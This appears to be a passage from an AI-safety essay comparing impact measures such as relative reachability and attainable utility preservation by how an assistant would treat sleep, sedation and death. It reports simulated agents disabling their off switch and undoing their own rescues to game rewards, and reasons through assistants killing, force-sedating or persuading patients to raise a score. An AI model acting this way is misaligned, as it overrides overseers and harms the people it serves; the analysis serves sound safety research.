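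## Measures that spare reversible losses or count retained abilities

An assistant built to raise a person's empowerment or goal-based power has a reason to prevent anything that lowers it, even a nap. Research on side effects, the unwanted changes a machine makes while doing its job, aims only to limit those changes. The machine receives rewards for an ordinary task and a penalty for options it destroys along the way. If the penalty depends on how easily those options can be restored, it should be small for sleep and large for death.

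### Penalizing lost reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. This discounts distant states just as goal-based power discounts distant goals, and a state that no policy can reach has a reachability of zero. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all states y:

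d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

At every step, the machine receives its task reward minus β times d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. Under relative reachability, each vase the machine breaks adds to the penalty. Older methods penalized the machine only for losing the ability to get back to its starting state, so once it had broken one vase, breaking 99 more added no further penalty.

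Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of reward functions instead of a set of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action a with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over reward functions

Here Qᵢ is the largest total discounted reward the machine could expect to collect under reward function i. The machine divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The reward functions can be random, and in the simulations five of them were enough to make the machine avoid side effects.

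The formula takes absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because a machine that is about to be shut down gains options by hiding from its operators. In their tests, the version that counted only losses disabled its off switch, and the full version did not.

Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure the machine's own options, so a person's death would matter only if it changed what the machine could do. In a comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner granted that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never affect such a machine's calculations.

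In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) base the penalty on other agents' losses instead. In one version, the machine's reward at the end of its task falls if the others can expect less than they could at the start, but doesn't rise if they can expect more. The machine therefore isn't penalized for an anesthetic that has worn off by then, or for keeping someone unconscious for the whole task and waking them just before it ends.

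The calculations below adapt relative reachability in the same way, so N is the number of steps the person would need. They count only losses, because gains were counted on account of the machine's own shutdown, and penalizing a person's gains would discourage curing them.

Suppose each step is an hour, γ is 0.99 and the states are the places in a town where the person could be. As with goal-based power, eight hours of sleep only delay everything the person could reach, which lowers their reachability by 7.7%. A drinking session in which the person gets nothing done for four hours lowers it by 3.9%. Death reduces it to zero.

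Krakovna and colleagues also tested a discount factor of one, which makes a state's reachability the probability of ever getting there. The measure then gives no penalty for sleep or drinking and still gives the full penalty for death. But it also gives no penalty for ten years of sedation, as long as the person could visit all the same places afterwards. With either discount factor, it does penalize missing an event that won't happen again, such as a daughter's wedding.

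The weight of the penalty, λ, also matters. In Turner and colleagues' method, an action that ends all further reward has a penalty of λ, which they set to 0.67 by default. If a person's death had that penalty and a task earned one point, the assistant would kill the person to complete the task, because 1 − 0.67 is positive. Any λ above 1 prevents this, but the assistant would still give an eight-hour anesthetic for the same reward up to a λ of about 12.9. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the system runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

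Death must also end all reward. Otherwise, a random reward function could give points for being dead, as it could for any other state, and a dead person would keep receiving them. With many reward functions, death would then reduce the person's attainable utility by only about half.

### What would have happened anyway

The penalty depends on the baseline as much as on the discount. A designer can compare the present state with the state when the assistant started, or with the state the world would have reached if the assistant had done nothing. The table gives the largest penalty in each case, with γ = 0.99 and a person who was awake and sober at the start.

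| Case | Compared with the starting state | Compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of natural sleep | 7.7% | 0 |
| Eight hours of anesthesia from the assistant | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Four hours lost to drinks the person buys | 3.9% | 0 |
| Four hours lost to drinks the assistant presses on them | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Death from an untreated illness | 100% | 0 |
| Death from the assistant's mistake | 100% | 100% |

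The starting-state baseline gives the assistant a reason to prevent all change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The machine's only task was to walk to a goal square, but with this baseline it took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. With an inaction baseline, it left the dish alone. An assistant with the starting-state baseline would similarly keep people awake, though it would also try to keep them alive.

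The inaction baseline does not penalize the machine for a person's natural sleep or natural death, because either would have happened anyway. In the comments on the 2020 post, Krakovna says that if someone dies while the agent is doing nothing, the death "is not part of the agent's impact on the world." Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their method uses a hypothetical second agent that starts from the baseline state, and rewards the machine for a future task only if both agents can complete it. The calculation therefore leaves out anything a person could no longer do by default.

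This baseline gives the wrong answer for a patient whose infected appendix will kill them tomorrow. Operating incurs a penalty for the hours of anesthesia, because the patient would otherwise have been awake, while letting the patient die incurs none. The assistant would operate only if it received a separate reward for saving the patient.

Even that reward can fail. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the machine was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With a discounted inaction baseline, the machine collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing. Similarly, a rescued patient would already be dead in the baseline, so the assistant receives a tiny penalty for every step the patient survives. Krakovna's later post suggests rewarding the machine for every state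 in which the task remains done, which here means rewarding it for each hour the patient is alive.

A stepwise baseline avoids this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the assistant is penalized for each change only once. To catch delayed effects, the assistant also predicts what would follow if it did nothing from then on. Suppose it gives a surgical patient a muscle relaxant, which stops the patient's breathing, and must then run a ventilator. If the assistant did nothing after the injection, the patient would suffocate, so it receives the penalty for a death as soon as it injects the drug, even if it intends to ventilate. After the injection, suffocation is the default, so failing to ventilate adds no further penalty.

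Krakovna's post describes the same problem with a car. Once the car is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian by default, so the machine has no reason to brake. The 2020 paper therefore recommends starting the baseline at the beginning of the task, when the pedestrian is unharmed and the patient is breathing.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can also hide harm when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing, so a stepwise penalty ignores coffee spilled in the car. By the same logic, an assistant in charge of a ventilator could injure the patient without penalty, because the patient would die without ventilation. Turner suggests using a simpler policy as the baseline instead of inactivity. In a hospital this might be routine care, but somebody would have to define it.

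A designer could also measure empowerment against a baseline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much influence a bystander loses under a trained assistant, compared with a reference policy. By this measure, a bystander who would be asleep under both policies loses nothing. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that comparing empowerment misses some losses, because empowerment depends on how many states are reachable and not on which ones. If an assistant closed off 50 of a person's 221 cells and opened 50 others, the person's empowerment would be unchanged. Relative reachability would count the loss of the first 50.

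### Counting what a sleeper can still do

A sleeping pianist can't play the piano, but she hasn't lost the ability to play. Philosophers explain this by distinguishing general from specific ability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player has the specific ability to serve when she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, but only the general ability when she is miles from a court with no racquet. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* compares abilities with the fragility of a vase, which remains fragile even when packed in bubble wrap.

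Sleep, unlike a missing racquet, is an obstacle inside the person. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's idea of a narrow ability, which depends only on a person's internal makeup. A pianist in deep sleep arguably lacks even the narrow ability to play. She can still have the general ability, because she has the narrow ability at most other times.

An assistant that protected only general abilities could imprison everybody without lowering the score, because a tennis player locked in a cell still has the general ability to serve. A measure based only on specific abilities would count too much as a loss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, for example, propose that a machine should finish in a state from which other agents' skills can begin, and a pianist's skill can't begin while the pianist is asleep.

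A compromise is to imagine the person awake and leave their surroundings as they are. Their capacity conditional on being awake is then

K(s) = E(s*)

where s* is the same state as s except that the person is awake, sober and free of drugs. A sleeping pianist with five bits of empowerment when awake still has five bits. So does an anesthetized patient, and so does a drunk person. A locked door lowers K because it is still locked in s*.

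The formula resembles a well-known theory of ability, the conditional analysis, on which someone has the ability to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. Both have trouble with people who can't try. A man in an irreversible coma might walk out of the hospital if he were awake, but he never will be. A corpse could do a great deal if it were alive. K therefore has to include the chance of waking:

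K(s) = Σ p(s*) E(s*), summed over the conditions to which the person may recover

The probabilities needn't add up to one, because never waking adds nothing to K. Suppose a coma patient who had five bits has a 40% chance of recovering fully, a 20% chance of recovering with three bits and a 40% chance of never waking. Then K is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.6 bits. For someone with five bits who is under an anesthetic with a one-in-100,000 chance of death, K is 4.99995 bits. For a dead person, it is zero.

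"Awake" also needs a careful definition. Patients in a vegetative state have periods when their eyes are open, so a model that tests only for wakefulness would classify them as already in s* and score them at zero. The definition must also require that the person can form a decision and carry it out.

K depends heavily on the prognosis. If an assistant lowers its estimate of recovery from 60% to 1%, the patient's score falls sharply although nothing about the patient has changed. The assistant then has little reason to continue treatment, which could make the estimate come true. Bodien and colleagues found signs of hidden awareness in a quarter of patients who didn't respond at the bedside, so estimates of recovery can easily be too low.

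A more basic problem is that K doesn't depend on when the person wakes. An assistant that maximizes K has a reason to make recovery more likely but not to make it sooner, so it would be indifferent between an hour of anesthesia and a year. And because awake people can have accidents, such as falling downstairs, the assistant could increase K by sedating everybody if long sedation ever became safer than ordinary life.

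K also leaves out what happens to a person in the meantime. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI systems, defines one kind of disempowerment by outcomes instead of capacities, so it can occur while someone's capacities are intact. If a woman's relatives sell her house while she is sedated, she wakes with her skills intact but without the house. K would count the loss of the house only once it was certain or likely, and wouldn't count the fact that she had no say in the sale.

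One remedy is to use two numbers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does for humanity as a whole. The first is people's present influence, from zero to one, and the second is the probability that meaningful human agency survives or returns. The paper counts a loss of control as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence, so a finite interruption doesn't qualify. Applied to one person, the first number would be near zero for both a sleeper and a corpse, but the second would be higher for the sleeper.

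An assistant still has to choose between actions, so a designer would probably combine K with present empowerment. If the score were 90% K and 10% present empowerment, a sleeper who has five bits when awake would score 4.5, and a dead person would score zero. The assistant would then raise its score by bringing patients round after surgery. It would also gain half a bit for every hour it cut from someone's sleep, unless its model included the harm of sleeping too little.

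### Control over going under and coming back

People object to forced sedation far more than to sleep, though both leave them helpless. That suggests scoring a person's control over entering and leaving the condition instead of what they can do while it lasts. The score can use the ordinary formula for channel capacity, with the output limited to whether the person becomes incapacitated (for entering) or when they recover (for leaving).

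If a patient can accept or refuse an anesthetic and the assistant always complies, the patient has one bit of control over whether they are sedated. That falls to 0.76 bits if the assistant overrides one refusal in ten, 0.32 bits if it overrides half of them, and zero if it sedates everyone.

| Case | Control over entering | Control over leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sleep | Over the hour, but not over whether to sleep at all | Through an alarm set beforehand |
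| Anesthesia with consent | One bit | Only through conditions agreed beforehand |
| Anesthesia without consent | None | None |
| A drinking session | One bit at the first drink, less at later ones | None until the alcohol wears off |
| Death | None, unless the person chooses it | None, ever |

This measure handles sleep well. Someone who can reliably set an alarm for any of eight hours has three bits of control over when they wake. An assistant that wakes them early to be productive, or switches off the alarm because they look tired, reduces this to zero. The measure also distinguishes the protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree from the hostage, although both have the same empowerment, because the protester had one bit of control over being tied up and the hostage had none.

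Death counts as a larger loss than forced sedation because it takes away more future control. A person with 30 more years to live would lose their say over about 11,000 nights of sleep, along with every operation and every drink, while sedation would take away their say over one afternoon. An unconscious accident victim has no control to lose, so the assistant can anesthetize them without lowering the score, and surgery that lets them wake up raises it.

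To measure a person's control over the first drink of the evening, the assistant has to model the person realistically, because an ideal controller can always refuse. A heavy drinker who will have the drink whatever they decided that morning has no control over entering the condition, while someone who drinks by choice has a full bit of control. An assistant using this measure would leave the second person alone and might help the first get treatment, much as a sensible friend would.

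Later in the evening it becomes unclear whose control to count. A woman who is sober at eight o'clock might ask the assistant to keep her car keys until morning, then demand them back at midnight. If the assistant always follows the first instruction, her earlier self has one bit of control over the keys and her later self has none. Always following the second reverses this. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worse than either policy, because each self would have only 0.19 bits if each instruction is equally likely to be "keep" or "return".

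The assistant could favor whichever self chooses more reliably. If alcohol reverses one decision in ten, the drunk woman can have at most 0.53 bits of empowerment and her sober self can have one, so the assistant should keep the keys. The same rule is dangerous in a hospital, where a patient might agree to sedation on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday out of fear. If the assistant's model treats fear as an impairment like alcohol, the patient can't withdraw consent. The designer has to decide which mental states count as malfunctions, just as in drawing the boundary of the agent.

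*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) chooses the earlier self. Its index of disempowerment is

what the person could have attained alone at the start − what they can now expect to attain

with both terms measured by the goals the person had at the start. The paper applies this to someone taking advice from an AI system. Applied to the woman with the keys, it would treat a crash as a loss however much she wanted to drive at midnight. But the starting point never moves. Someone who changed their mind soberly over twenty years would still have their life scored by their old goals, and the paper leaves changes in a person's goals to future work.

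### Protection, permission and knowledge

An assistant using any of these measures would treat killing someone as far more serious than a night's sleep, but the measures protect different things and require different knowledge.

| Measure | What it protects | What it permits | What the assistant must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reachability, compared with inaction | Options the person would have had without the assistant | Deaths that the assistant could have prevented | What would have happened if it had done nothing |
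| Capacity conditional on being awake | What the person could do after recovering | Sedation of any length | The chance of recovery, and how complete it would be |
| Control over entering and leaving | The person's say over when they are incapacitated | Harm that the person freely chooses, if it doesn't reduce later control | What the person chose, when, and in what condition |

The knowledge is hardest to get for the last of these. Two sleeping patients can be in exactly the same physical state even though only one consented to the drug, so the assistant needs a reliable record of the past. It would also have an incentive to persuade patients to consent, because a patient it has talked into an operation has the same record as one who wanted the operation from the beginning.

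The measures give different results when a patient refuses life-saving surgery. With an inaction baseline, the assistant respects the refusal, but it would just as readily ignore a patient who begged for the operation. If it maximizes K, it operates by force, because the patient will have five bits afterwards instead of zero. If it adds up control over all future occasions, it also operates, since overriding one refusal preserves thousands of later choices. To protect the refusal, the designer would have to forbid the assistant from trading a person's present control for more control later.
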